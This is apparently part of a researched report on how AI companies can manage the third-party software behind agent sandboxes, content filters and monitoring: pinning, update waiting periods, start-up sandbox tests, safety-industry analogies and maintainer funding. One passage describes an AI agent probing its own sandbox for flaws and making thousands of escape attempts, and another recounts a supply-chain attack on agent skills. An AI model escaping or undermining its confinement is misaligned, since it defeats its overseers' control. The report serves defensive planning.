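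Different components also cost more to build, test and update. NIST's guidance, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-29*, recommends a variety of technologies to protect against common failures, including supply-chain attacks, but warns that the added complexity can lead to mistakes. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse flight software on several aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between engineers, which helps them catch errors in the requirements. Each company used more than one type of processor.

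Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several diverse versions are more reliable than one good version and worth the cost in the long run. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this is always true. In data from another experiment, the benefit of majority voting ranged from about twofold to 64-fold and was smallest where the individual versions were most reliable. Companies may therefore gain least from diversity where their components are already very good.

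Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that AI has made it much cheaper to write a second version of a program. But someone still has to review and maintain the second version, and an unmaintained version soon becomes another weak point.

Products from different suppliers may also share flaws. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes an unsafe way of receiving data that developers had copied between programs for running AI models, sometimes line for line. The affected programs included software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, as well as vLLM and its rival SGLang. A company that ran one filter on vLLM and another on SGLang as a precaution could have had the same flaw in both.

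Variety can increase the risk if an attacker needs to defeat only one component. A company that keeps copies of its model weights with two cloud providers is less likely to lose them, but it gives a thief two places to steal them from. Variety improves security when the attacker has to defeat every component. For example, a company could run gVisor inside a virtual machine, so that a program would have to break out of both to reach the host. The two isolate programs differently, and their maintainers already test and repair them for many other users, so the company would get some independence without relying on obscure software.

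## What can an AI company do about software it does not control?

An AI company can decide which versions of other people's software it installs, when it installs them, and whether its agents keep running while a safeguard is broken. It can't stop Apple from changing Seatbelt or Google from closing Perspective. Deciding when to update is hardest, because waiting protects against releases that attackers have tampered with but leaves known flaws unfixed.

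### Listing and pinning components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with their versions and suppliers. It saves time when an attack happens, though it does not prevent one. After PyPI blocked the poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a company with a current list could search it for those version numbers instead of asking every team. The list has to include indirect dependencies. For example, the engineer who caught the LiteLLM malware had received it through an old plugin in his code editor.

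An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the code inside a product, so it would miss much of what safeguards depend on, such as Ubuntu's policy on namespaces, the macOS version that determines how Seatbelt behaves, or a rented content filter. An AI company has to add these itself and record which protection would stop working without each one. For instance, the list for Codex's sandbox should include the search tool ripgrep, because the sandbox uses it to find the files it hides.

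Pinning fixes a dependency at one exact version, so a poisoned new release has no effect until someone decides to install it. It also makes reviews more useful. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at SafeDep demonstrated in January on skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an AI agent. A skill's author writes a harmless script that needs a library but doesn't specify its version. A reviewer finds nothing wrong, because the library is still harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the script installs it the next time it runs, although no file in the skill has changed. Pinning the library would prevent this and take the author almost no effort.

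Pinning a component by its fingerprint protects an AI company if attackers move the component's version label to malicious code, as they did with Trivy.

Pinning only a few components can increase the risk from malicious updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates for a large sample of JavaScript projects. As expected, projects that pinned their direct dependencies ended up with more outdated and vulnerable packages. But those with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, about a quarter of the GitHub projects in the sample, also became more exposed to malicious updates. npm, the JavaScript package manager, tries to install one shared copy of each package. A pinned version can force it to install a second copy, which probably brings in further packages that nobody has pinned.

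A finished application can use a lock file to record the exact version of every package it depends on, including indirect dependencies. But a library can't pass its lock file on to the programs that use it, and npm may choose newer versions whenever a developer regenerates the file. Two broader changes would help, though a single AI company can't arrange either. He et al. calculate that if 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies to exact versions, the average spread of malicious updates through npm would fall by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm also let packages pass on their full lists of pinned versions.

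A familiar danger of pinning is that people forget about the pin, as Arrakis's developers apparently did for 471 days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that a product's policy on pins is the most important variable for the companies that run these sandboxes. Every pin therefore needs a person responsible for reviewing it and a date for the next review.

### Copies, forks and signatures

A company can also keep a copy of a dependency in its own code. Codex includes its own bubblewrap so that it behaves consistently across Linux distributions, according to a guide on Mintlify, a documentation platform. The copy remains available if the original project disappears, and no outsider can change it. But the company has to notice each security fix and import it. Since Codex now prefers the system's bubblewrap when one is installed, OpenAI has to track flaws in both.

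Forking a project, which means developing a separate version from its source code, is the strongest protection against withdrawal or neglect. A company that needed libxml2 could have forked it when its maintainer left, but it would then have had to handle just as many bug reports with less help. As a fork diverges from the original, upstream fixes also become harder to apply. This is manageable for a tool as small as bubblewrap but would be a huge job for the Linux kernel. Outsiders can't fork Seatbelt or Perspective at all because they are closed products.

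Other measures help a company check where a release came from. Sigstore, a free signing service from the Linux Foundation, ties a signature to the account or automated system that made it and records the signature in a public log. SLSA, a set of security levels for building software, calls for a signed record, known as provenance, of which source code went into a release and which system built it.

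A company that required signed provenance could have rejected the poisoned LiteLLM versions, because the attackers uploaded them directly with stolen credentials. This check works only for projects whose genuine releases have provenance, since otherwise missing provenance isn't evidence of tampering. Nor can the check identify a dishonest maintainer such as Jia Tan, who planted a backdoor in xz and was authorized to sign its releases.

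A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets an identical file. If two independent builds differ, someone may have tampered with one of the build machines. Comparing builds wouldn't have exposed the xz backdoor, because anyone rebuilding from the release file would have gotten the same backdoored file. Comparing the release file with the public repository could have revealed the altered build script.

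### How long to wait before an update

An AI company can lower its risk from malicious releases of popular packages by waiting a week before installing new versions, because such releases rarely last long. In September 2025, an attacker poisoned chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than two billion weekly downloads, and npm removed the poisoned versions after roughly two hours. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review by the engineer William Woodruff of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. A seven-day wait would have avoided most of these attacks, including the one on LiteLLM.

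Developers were slow to adopt such waiting periods. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has offered them since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted a wait by the end of April 2026, most commonly seven days. GitHub has since made a three-day wait the default for updates that don't fix security flaws. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that three days is long enough to avoid most quickly detected malware without holding updates back more than necessary.

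*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* makes a moral objection to waiting, arguing that people who wait to install new releases rely on others to install the malware first and get hacked. This is partly right, since a victim was the first to report the LiteLLM malware. But security companies also scan new releases without using them in their products, and a delay gives them time to finish. If everybody waited, malware would still be detected, but detection would depend more on these scanners and probably take longer.

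Waiting before installing an upgrade does little against a hidden backdoor. The security company Snyk applies a fixed 21-day wait to the upgrades it proposes automatically, and even that would have been too short for the xz backdoor. A wait also has to be counted from an accurate date. For the components of automated builds, Dependabot has counted from the date of the code change rather than the release. The Trivy attackers copied old dates onto their malicious changes, so a wait counted from those dates might not have delayed the changes at all.

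A waiting period before adopting new versions is most useful for components that come from npm, where a new version is available worldwide within seconds. A Linux distribution has its own packagers between the upstream project and the user, and Debian normally holds a new version for two to ten days before moving it from its "unstable" branch to "testing". Anthropic tells Claude Code's Linux users to install bubblewrap and socat from their distribution, so those two have already been through some of this process, but the optional part of the sandbox that comes through npm has not.

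### A different rule for urgent fixes

A seven-day wait becomes dangerous when the new release fixes a flaw that attackers know about. Attackers were using the Artifactory flaw of August 2026 four days after the fix came out, so a customer who waited a week would have been exposed to these attacks for about three days. AI has made such attacks cheaper to prepare. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave AI agents public fixes to the Linux kernel. The agents that turned them into working attacks on Android took a median of 14.3 hours and $321.

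A sensible rule is to wait seven days before installing ordinary releases from package registries, but to install a release immediately if it fixes a published flaw in the version the company is running. Some tools already support this. Dependabot's security updates skip the waiting period. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir programming language, lifts the wait for a package if the installed version has a security advisory against it.

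The table compares this rule with the two simpler policies.

| Event | Install everything at once | Always wait seven days | Wait, except for published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned release withdrawn within hours, as with LiteLLM | Company installs the malware | Avoided | Avoided |
| Published flaw that attackers use after four days, as with Artifactory | Fixed in time | About three days of attacks | Fixed in time |
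| Backdoor hidden for five weeks, as with xz | Company installs the backdoor | Company installs the backdoor | Company installs the backdoor |
| Flaw that the maintainer fixes without announcing it | Fixed at once | Open for seven more days | Open for seven more days |
| Poisoned release that poses as a security fix | Company installs the malware | Avoided if someone detects it within a week | Company installs the malware unless a reviewer stops it |

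The last two rows show the drawback of the rule. An attacker who has taken over a package can describe malware as an urgent fix. A company should therefore act on an advisory from an independent database, not on the release notes alone, and have someone compare the changes with the flaw they are meant to fix. That reviewer has to be available on short notice, sometimes twice in one week.

Unannounced fixes are harder to deal with, because a company often can't tell which updates are urgent. gVisor's developers have released fixes months before publishing the flaws, and only three of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian's agents exploited had appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study. It is probably better to install every update to the kernel, gVisor and macOS promptly, after testing it, since a stranger can't publish a new version of these with one stolen registry password.

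The US government has adopted a similar system of priorities. CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies in June to patch dangerous flaws quickly and let them patch less dangerous ones later. A flaw's priority depends on whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. The shortest deadline is three days, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

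Even immediate patching is sometimes too late. VulnCheck, a security company that keeps its own list of exploited flaws, found that attackers had used 23% of the flaws on its list for the first half of 2026 on or before the day the CVE was published. CISA therefore also requires agencies, in some cases, to check whether someone broke in before the agency installed the patch. An AI company that runs dangerous tests can also stop them until there is a fix. OpenAI did this in July but restarted its tests too early.

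### Testing the sandbox before the agent starts

An AI company can check that a sandbox blocks forbidden actions by running a small script inside it before the agent starts. Confirming that bubblewrap is installed doesn't show this. The script tries to read a decoy key file, write outside the project folder and connect to an address that isn't on the allowed list. If any of these actions succeeds, the product refuses to start the agent. The script also reads a file that it is allowed to read, because a script that never ran would otherwise seem to have passed.

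Codex has a command that developers could use to build such a test. According to the guide on Mintlify, `codex sandbox linux` runs any command under the sandbox's restrictions, and the Mac equivalent can also list everything that Seatbelt denied. Developers would still have to write the test and make the agent's launch depend on the result.

Trying a forbidden action is more reliable than reading the settings. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov inspected Cloud Hypervisor, its 32 worker threads (strands of work that a program runs in parallel) had seccomp filters, but its main thread did not. Anyone who checked only the main thread would have concluded that the product didn't use seccomp.

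A start-up test would catch many of the failures that give no warning. It would show if a typo like Jia Tan's had removed Landlock from an agent's sandbox, or if an operating-system update had made part of the sandbox ineffective. If the project contained a decoy password file, the test could also show that ripgrep was skipping files. It would not find an unknown kernel flaw, or a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal.

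The test is useful only if the product stops when the test fails. By default, Claude Code does not stop when its sandbox can't start. The company also needs a quick way to repair the sandbox, or its developers will look for a way around the test.

### How makers of medical devices accept outside software

Medical devices have run on general-purpose software for decades. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls it "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software that was not developed for the device, and older software without adequate development records. If the standard applied to an AI agent's sandbox, bubblewrap and the Linux kernel would both count as SOUP.

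The company that uses the software is responsible for it, and the supplier doesn't have to promise anything. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), a manufacturer that uses off-the-shelf software gives up control over its development but "still bears the responsibility" for the device's safety.

The manufacturer has to list every component in a device, and *SOUP List (Software of Unknown Provenance)* (Eidel, 2022) provides a template based on the standard. If a malfunction could injure someone, the manufacturer also has to record what it needs from each component, what the component needs in order to run, and whether any known bug could cause harm. *SOUP IEC 62304 Compliance Guide for Medical Device Manufacturers* (Chen, 2026) explains that a component inherits the safety class of the system around it. Even a simple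 logging library gets the strictest class if it is part of software that calculates drug doses, unless the manufacturer can show that its failure can't affect the calculation.

Medical device manufacturers test only the software functions their device needs. The Johner Institute, which advises manufacturers, points out that nobody could specify and test a whole operating system. A device might need the operating system to read a disk and use a network, so the manufacturer tests those functions. When a component changes, the FDA recommends retesting the whole system, because the change could affect other parts in ways the manufacturer can't see.

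After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor bug reports, release notes and vulnerability databases. If it finds a problem, its options range from replacing the component to telling customers to stop using the device. For the riskiest devices, the FDA also wants evidence that the supplier's development methods are suitable and that someone can maintain the software if the supplier stops. If the manufacturer can't get evidence about the methods or reduce the risk in another way, it may have to choose different software. The guidance isn't legally binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it when they apply for approval. It also describes a start-up check, in which a device that finds the wrong software version warns the operator and shuts down safely.

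An AI company could keep a similar record for each dependency. The example below is for bubblewrap.

| What to record | Entry for bubblewrap in an agent's sandbox |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact version, and whether the agent uses the system's copy or a bundled one |
| What the sandbox needs from it | Commands can't write outside the project, read hidden files or bypass the proxy |
| What it needs in order to work | User namespaces and, on Ubuntu 24.04, an AppArmor exemption |
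| Test | Forbidden reads, writes and connections at every start |
| What to monitor | Security notices from bubblewrap and the kernel, and changes to Ubuntu's policy |
| Plan if support ends | Fork it, or move the agent to a virtual machine |

A company can fill in such a form without thinking carefully. The sample entry in Eidel's template rates a component as low-risk because it is commonly used, well tested and maintained by a large organisation. That is reasonable for a tool that displays a mobile app, but xz was also commonly used when someone put a backdoor in it.

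### Nuclear plants and cars

Parts that perform a safety function in US nuclear plants normally have to come from suppliers with a nuclear quality programme, but few makers of valves, relays or digital controllers have one. Federal rules therefore allow a plant, or a company working for it, to buy an ordinary part and establish that it is good enough, through a process called commercial-grade dedication.

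The buyer first documents the part's "critical characteristics", the properties it must have to do its safety job. It then verifies them by testing the part, surveying the supplier's quality controls, watching the part being made or studying its performance record. For digital equipment, the industry's guidance adds dependability, which includes how the supplier wrote the software and how it deals with errors, because tests can't cover everything a program might do. The manufacturer may never learn that its part is in a nuclear plant. Whoever dedicates the part has to keep the records, watch for defects and report serious ones to the regulator.

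ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, has a procedure for qualifying existing software components. The carmaker or its supplier documents what the component must do, how to configure it, which known errors it has and how it behaves when something goes wrong. Tests must cover both normal operation and failures. The qualification applies only to the unchanged component in its intended use, so the carmaker or supplier has to monitor it for new errors and assess it again after an update. This procedure suits a small library much better than the Linux kernel.

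ELISA, a Linux Foundation project that began in 2019, helps companies that want to use Linux where a failure could injure people. Its members analyse how the kernel could fail in particular systems and develop shared methods and tools for arguing that a system is safe. In one of their examples, Linux displays the warning lights on a car dashboard, and a separate watchdog responds if the display stops working correctly. Linux can therefore contain errors, as long as the watchdog detects the dangerous ones. ELISA does not offer a certified kernel, and it says it can't take over companies' legal responsibilities.

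### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Like the maker of an insulin pump, an AI company knows what it is using a component for, and the component's maintainer usually doesn't. It is reasonable to ask the AI company, too, to state what it needs from the component, test whether the component provides it, and prepare for the maintainer to stop supporting it.

The pace of updates is a bigger problem. Chen suggests checking vulnerability databases monthly, assessing critical flaws immediately and making routine updates every three to six months. But new kernel CVEs appear every day, and AI is adding to the number of known flaws. By the end of October 2026, about 2,600 public vulnerability records named an AI system as a finder, according to *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*. An AI company can't hold a committee meeting for every update,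 but it can rerun an automated test of its sandbox in minutes, which is much easier than retesting a car. Frequent updates therefore don't rule out the method.

The more serious difference is that an AI system may look for flaws in the software that confines it, while a drug pump doesn't search its operating system for a way to give a larger dose. Testing and past use are good evidence when future conditions resemble past ones, but a capable model can look for inputs that nobody has tried. Many companies had used Artifactory for years, but that was little evidence of how well it would withstand OpenAI's models. Medical devices and cars also face human attackers, but those attackers are usually outside the system, while an agent starts inside its sandbox and can make thousands of attempts.

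For agents with such skills, the company therefore needs adversarial tests as well as a list of required functions. It can have a strong model attack the sandbox inside a second, separate layer of isolation, and repeat the test whenever the model or an important component changes. A failed attack doesn't prove the sandbox is secure, since the next model may be better at attacking it. A watchdog like the dashboard's is still useful if it runs on a separate machine that the agent can't reach.

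### What safety frameworks say about dependencies

The leading AI companies publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks from their models, and these mention other people's software mainly in connection with the theft of model weights. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy list a software inventory and supply-chain security among the measures the company expects to use to protect the weights of its more dangerous models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also from 2025, gives software supply-chain security as an example of a security control. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on security levels developed by the research organisation RAND, which also cover the supply chain.

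The same documents cover the software behind content filters, agent sandboxes and monitoring in less detail. They call for evidence that these safeguards work well enough, but they don't set out a procedure for handling an update to the kernel, a tokenizer or a container tool that could make the evidence out of date. The medical and automotive rules call for reassessing the system when a component changes. An AI company could add the same commitment to its framework, naming the components that each safeguard needs and the tests it will repeat after every update.

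## Who should pay to maintain this software?

Pinning, waiting and testing are of little use if nobody upstream is writing fixes. For much of the open-source software behind AI safeguards, no user has to pay for that work, and a company that contributes nothing gets the same repaired version as one that helps fund it. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Suppose ten companies use the same free tool to confine their AI agents, and every $1,000 of maintenance saves each company $250. Together they save $2,500 for every $1,000 spent, so the work is worth doing. But a company that pays for it alone spends $1,000 to save $250, and it would save the same $250 if a rival paid. If all ten wait for someone else to pay, the work doesn't get done.

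The result changes if one user has much more at stake than the others. A company that saved $1,500 would be better off paying the whole bill, even though the other nine would benefit without paying.

Neglecting software can create far more work for its users than maintaining it would have. Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging library, came to light in 2021. *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (OpenSSF, 2026) reports that dealing with it took about 10% of a year's security effort across the industry. Yet nearly half of critical open-source software still relies on one or two low-paid maintainers, according to *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026).

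### From Heartbleed to the March 2026 grants

Funding has tended to come after a disaster. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and about a dozen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. Among other things, the initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

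OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security group, took over this work in 2020. After Log4Shell, Google and Microsoft backed Alpha-Omega, a grant-maker that began at the foundation in 2022. Germany's government started its Sovereign Tech Fund the same year.

The largest recent gift is the $12.5 million that Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in March 2026. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers deal with the large number of flaws that AI tools are finding. Alpha-Omega's earlier grants totaled just over $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation, so this is a large increase.

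Anthropic has also made gifts of its own. In January it promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years. Part of the money will go towards tools that check every package uploaded to PyPI, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*. PyPI has mostly acted on reports from users, as it did with the poisoned versions of LiteLLM. The gift will also support the foundation's ordinary work, including running PyPI. In April, Anthropic gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation (2026), which hosts many widely used projects.

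The Apache gift was part of Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Anthropic's Mythos model to secure software. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* also lists $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The $2.5 million may be Anthropic's share of the March grants rather than additional money. AWS put its share of those grants at $2.5 million, and an equal split among the five corporate groups involved would give Anthropic the same amount.

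| Funder | Amount | Recipient | Purpose or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and their subsidiaries | $12.5 million | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | Helping maintainers handle AI-found flaws |
| Anthropic | $1.5 million over two years | Python Software Foundation | Mainly the security of Python and PyPI |
| Anthropic | $1.5 million | Apache Software Foundation | Infrastructure, security and community |
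| OpenAI | $1 million fund | Projects that apply | API credits, up to $25,000 per project |
| GitHub and partners | About $1.9 million | 188 projects | Security training and later check-ins |
| Sovereign Tech Fund | Over €23.5 million by November 2024 | More than 60 technologies | Contracts for agreed work |

These are small sums for the donors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February 2026 that it expected capital investments of $175–185 billion that year, much of it for AI. At that rate, Alphabet would spend $12.5 million in under 40 minutes. Sentry, a far smaller company that makes error-monitoring software, gave $1 million to open source in 2026, up from $750,000 the year before (Miricioiu, 2026, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*).

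Some of the support comes as free use of AI models rather than cash. OpenAI's *Codex open source fund* offered credits for using its models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered maintainers six months of their $200-a-month subscriptions, which saves $1,200 for a maintainer who would otherwise have bought one. Credits and subscriptions can help maintainers check bug reports faster, but they don't provide an income. Anthropic's offer was for projects with at least 5,000 stars on GitHub or a million npm downloads, according to Willison (2026). Both thresholds measure popularity, which is a poor guide to how much harm a project's failure could do.

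### Does any of it reach the sandboxes?

Very little of this money visibly goes to the software that confines AI agents. The March announcement named no sandbox project as a recipient. The Linux kernel's security list does now have a paid full-time developer, which helps every Linux sandbox.

GitHub's fund has supported some software that other safeguards use. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) lists curl, Python and PyPI among the 67 projects in the fund's third round. Bubblewrap, socat, ripgrep and ClamAV are not on that list or among the 50 projects in GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era*.

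One likely reason is that funders often look for projects with many downloads or many dependent packages. Bubblewrap reaches most users through their Linux distribution, so it hardly appears in npm or PyPI statistics. Two leading coding agents need it, but a funder would have to read their installation instructions to find that out.

### Does funding make software safer?

*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) tries to measure what the German fund had achieved. It covers 12 code repositories from four of the fund's earliest projects: curl, PyPI, the Ruby language's package system and tools for the Fortran language. Domenech Burin works for the agency that runs the fund.

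Nobody can observe what these repositories would have done without the money, so the study estimates it. It identifies patterns shared by the activity of 62 similar but unfunded repositories since 2015. It then fits those patterns to each funded repository's history and projects them forward from the date of the contract. The estimated effect of the money is the difference between the repository's actual activity and the projection.

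By this estimate, funded repositories recorded about 144% more code changes than they would have without funding, and accepted about 176% more proposed changes. Users and developers also opened about 249% more issues (bug reports or feature requests). The study found no significant effect on the number of issues closed, contributors or releases. The estimates vary widely between projects, so the percentages are only rough.

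There were an estimated 48% or so fewer releases than expected, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and the model fitted releases less well. The result is a little worrying because a fix in a project's repository does nothing for most sandboxes until it is released. A funder that cares about safeguards should therefore check that the project releases its fixes.

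More activity doesn't necessarily mean better security. The Atlantic Council's *O$$ security* examined the 1,000 most downloaded packages on each of PyPI and npm. It compared signs of funding, such as GitHub sponsorship, with an automated score from zero to ten for how well a project follows good security practices. Funded projects tended to score somewhat better, as did projects with several sources of money. The Atlantic Council's answer to whether more money leads to better security was "kind of". But the data come from a single point in time, and well-run projects may be better at attracting donors. The score also doesn't measure how often attackers succeed.

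Funders publish figures on their own work but do not say what would have happened without it. OpenSSF (2026) reports that Alpha-Omega spent $5.8 million on 14 projects in 2025 and completed more than 60 audits and similar engagements. It also reports that 52 vulnerabilities were fixed through such work.

The clearest benefit of funding may be that it keeps skilled people in their jobs. Alpha-Omega pays for two security posts at the Python Software Foundation, one of them devoted to PyPI, according to Linuxiac's *Python Software Foundation Receives $1.5 Million From Anthropic*. When an attacker uploads malware, a registry needs someone at work who has the authority to block it. Having such a person is obviously useful, but a funder can't tell from this whether a third post would be as useful as the second.

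### Paying for fixes as well as discoveries

Finding flaws now takes little effort. According to AWS, Anthropic reported in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found and validated more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Maintainers already struggle to review what AI tools find, so funding only more searching can leave them worse off.

Project Glasswing has up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash. Maintainers can use the credits to write and test fixes as well as to find vulnerabilities, but the credits don't pay for their time. The March donors seem to have recognised this. Google's Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) write in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* that the grants should move security work "beyond vulnerability discovery to actually deploying fixes".

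Even a rich company can struggle to keep up with reports of security flaws. Google has temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source reward programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Invest $12.5 Million in Open Source Security*.

Paying outsiders for fixes also has problems when AI can write a plausible change in minutes. ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, ended its paid contributor programme in November (Gooding, 2026, *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*). It is probably better to pay the people who decide which changes to accept.

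The German fund and GitHub both attach conditions that favour completed work. The fund signs contracts of at least €50,000, lasting six to 24 months. Curl's contract included sorting through and resolving 122 known bugs. GitHub pays each project $6,000 during a three-week training course, then $2,000 at each of two security check-ins over the following year. That schedule rewards projects for continuing, but $10,000 is a small sum when a single project can receive a serious report every day.

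### Voluntary gifts

The best argument for voluntary gifts is that they can start at once, because they need no new law or billing system and AI companies know which software their products rely on. The March grants also show that competitors can pool their money. A maintainer then deals with one grant-maker instead of seven companies, and no single donor controls the project.

A gift can end whenever the donor's budget or interests change. Anthropic's agreement with the Python Software Foundation lasts two years, but people will need PyPI for decades. Donors also tend to choose famous projects, because a gift to Python brings more publicity than a gift to socat. Alpha-Omega, which has paid for package registries' security staff since 2022, wants the registries to become financially self-sustaining.

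### Charges by package registries

Unlike most open-source projects, package registries can deal with free riding directly by refusing service to companies that don't pay. The registries expect to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, at a cost of millions of dollars. A charge of one dollar per million downloads would raise $10 million, and most developers would never notice it.

Heavy users could bear most of the cost. Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main registry for the Java language, and its *From Abuse to Alignment* reports that 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of use there. Sonatype has started by charging publishers rather than downloaders. Since 1 October 2026, publishing a package of any size to support a commercial product has required a paid subscription. Ordinary community projects still publish for free, according to Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits*.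 Sonatype's *Walking the Walk on Package Registry Sustainability* reports that Packagist, the registry for the PHP language, is making its own funding changes.

The main objection to charging publishers is that a fair price is hard to set. Sonatype first limited files, releases and storage, but publishers replied that these amounts depend largely on how a project builds its software. Charging by downloads would match the price more closely to a package's value, but publishers can't control how popular their packages become. In *An Update on Maven Central Publisher Pro* (2026), Sonatype worries that the wrong pricing could cause "fragmentation into thousands of separate commercial repositories". That would harm security as well as convenience, because a poisoned package is much harder to withdraw from thousands of registries than from one.

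Limits on publishing could also delay a fix. An urgent security release counts in full towards a project's monthly limit at Maven Central, although a project that exceeds the limit gets 30 days before Sonatype blocks anything.

Even a well-designed charge funds only the registry. It could keep PyPI's security staff employed, but it would not pay the people who write the packages or those who maintain bubblewrap.

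### Public money

Governments can solve the free-rider problem by funding maintenance through taxes, because every company that benefits then has to contribute. They already pay for roads and water systems for similar reasons. A public fund can also support dull but important libraries that no company wants to adopt, such as libxml2. Few of the companies that use it have enough at stake to pay for it alone.

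The Sovereign Tech Fund has shown that this can work on a modest scale. By November 2024, it had put more than €23.5 million into over 60 technologies (Groh and Krakenbürger, *The Sovereign Tech Fund*). It continues to make large grants, including one of more than €1 million to KDE, a Linux desktop (Nestor, *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development*, June 2026).

The European Commission plans to create an Open Source Maintenance Instrument and mobilise €2 billion for open source over seven years, according to the Open Source Initiative. It would also draw up a list of critical dependencies to guide its spending. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* had called for at least €350 million from the EU budget, in a fund that companies and national governments could also pay into. The Commission's plans still depend on legislation, so maintainers can't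 count on the money yet.

Public money can also come with political conditions. The Python Software Foundation withdrew its application for a US National Science Foundation grant in October 2025. It's FOSS's *After Rejecting US Government's Aid Over DEI* links the decision to the government's terms on diversity programmes. Anthropic's gift came three months later, and Willison (2026) called it especially welcome after the withdrawal. A project that relied entirely on one government would have found it harder to refuse such terms.

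### Hiring maintainers or buying the project

A company whose product depends on a piece of software has a strong reason to maintain it, and a salary gives maintainers steadier income than a grant. Google already pays employees to maintain gVisor, and Amazon does the same for Firecracker. AI companies have also begun to buy whole projects. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, a program for running JavaScript, on which Claude Code is built. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Astral, which makes popular tools for Python developers. Both buyers said the tools would remain open source.

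The two purchases show that these companies will make acquisitions to secure software they need, although neither was of an AI safeguard. The drawback is that one user then controls software the others depend on. The owner can put its own product first, neglect features that only its rivals need, or lose interest in the software altogether. An open-source licence lets the rivals fork the code, but they would then have to find new people to maintain it.

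Hiring a maintainer without buying the project avoids much of this, particularly if several companies do it. But volunteers don't always welcome paid colleagues. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) cites evidence that some Rust volunteers thought paid developers lacked "personal attachment" and did boring work. Much of what sandbox users need is boring work, though, such as testing old versions and checking bug reports.

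Bubblewrap is an unusually easy case because it is small and two wealthy companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, depend on it. If its current maintainers wanted the help, the companies could share the cost of a part-time maintainer through a neutral foundation. If one company refused, the other would probably still gain by paying the whole cost, because a serious flaw in its agent's sandbox would be far more expensive.

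## Who should be responsible for it, and under what rules?

European Union (EU) law already answers part of this question. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the seller is based. It places most of the responsibility on the company that sells the finished product and very little on people who give away its components. Rules written specifically for AI barely address the subject.

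### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Under the CRA, a company that markets a digital product under its own name is a "manufacturer", even if the product is free to download. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers have to assess their products' security risks, release them without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and list their components in an SBOM. They then have to fix flaws in the whole product, including components that other people wrote, for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

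A manufacturer may use an uncertified component, but it must exercise "due diligence". For example, it can check whether the component gets regular security updates, look it up in vulnerability databases or run extra tests. The backdoored release of xz would have passed the first two checks. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also tell the maintainer and share any fix it writes. If OpenAI repaired a flaw in its own copy of bubblewrap, it would have to offer the repair to bubblewrap's maintainers.

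Volunteers who publish free software without making money from it have no duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). They can accept donations and remain exempt, as long as they aren't trying to make a profit.

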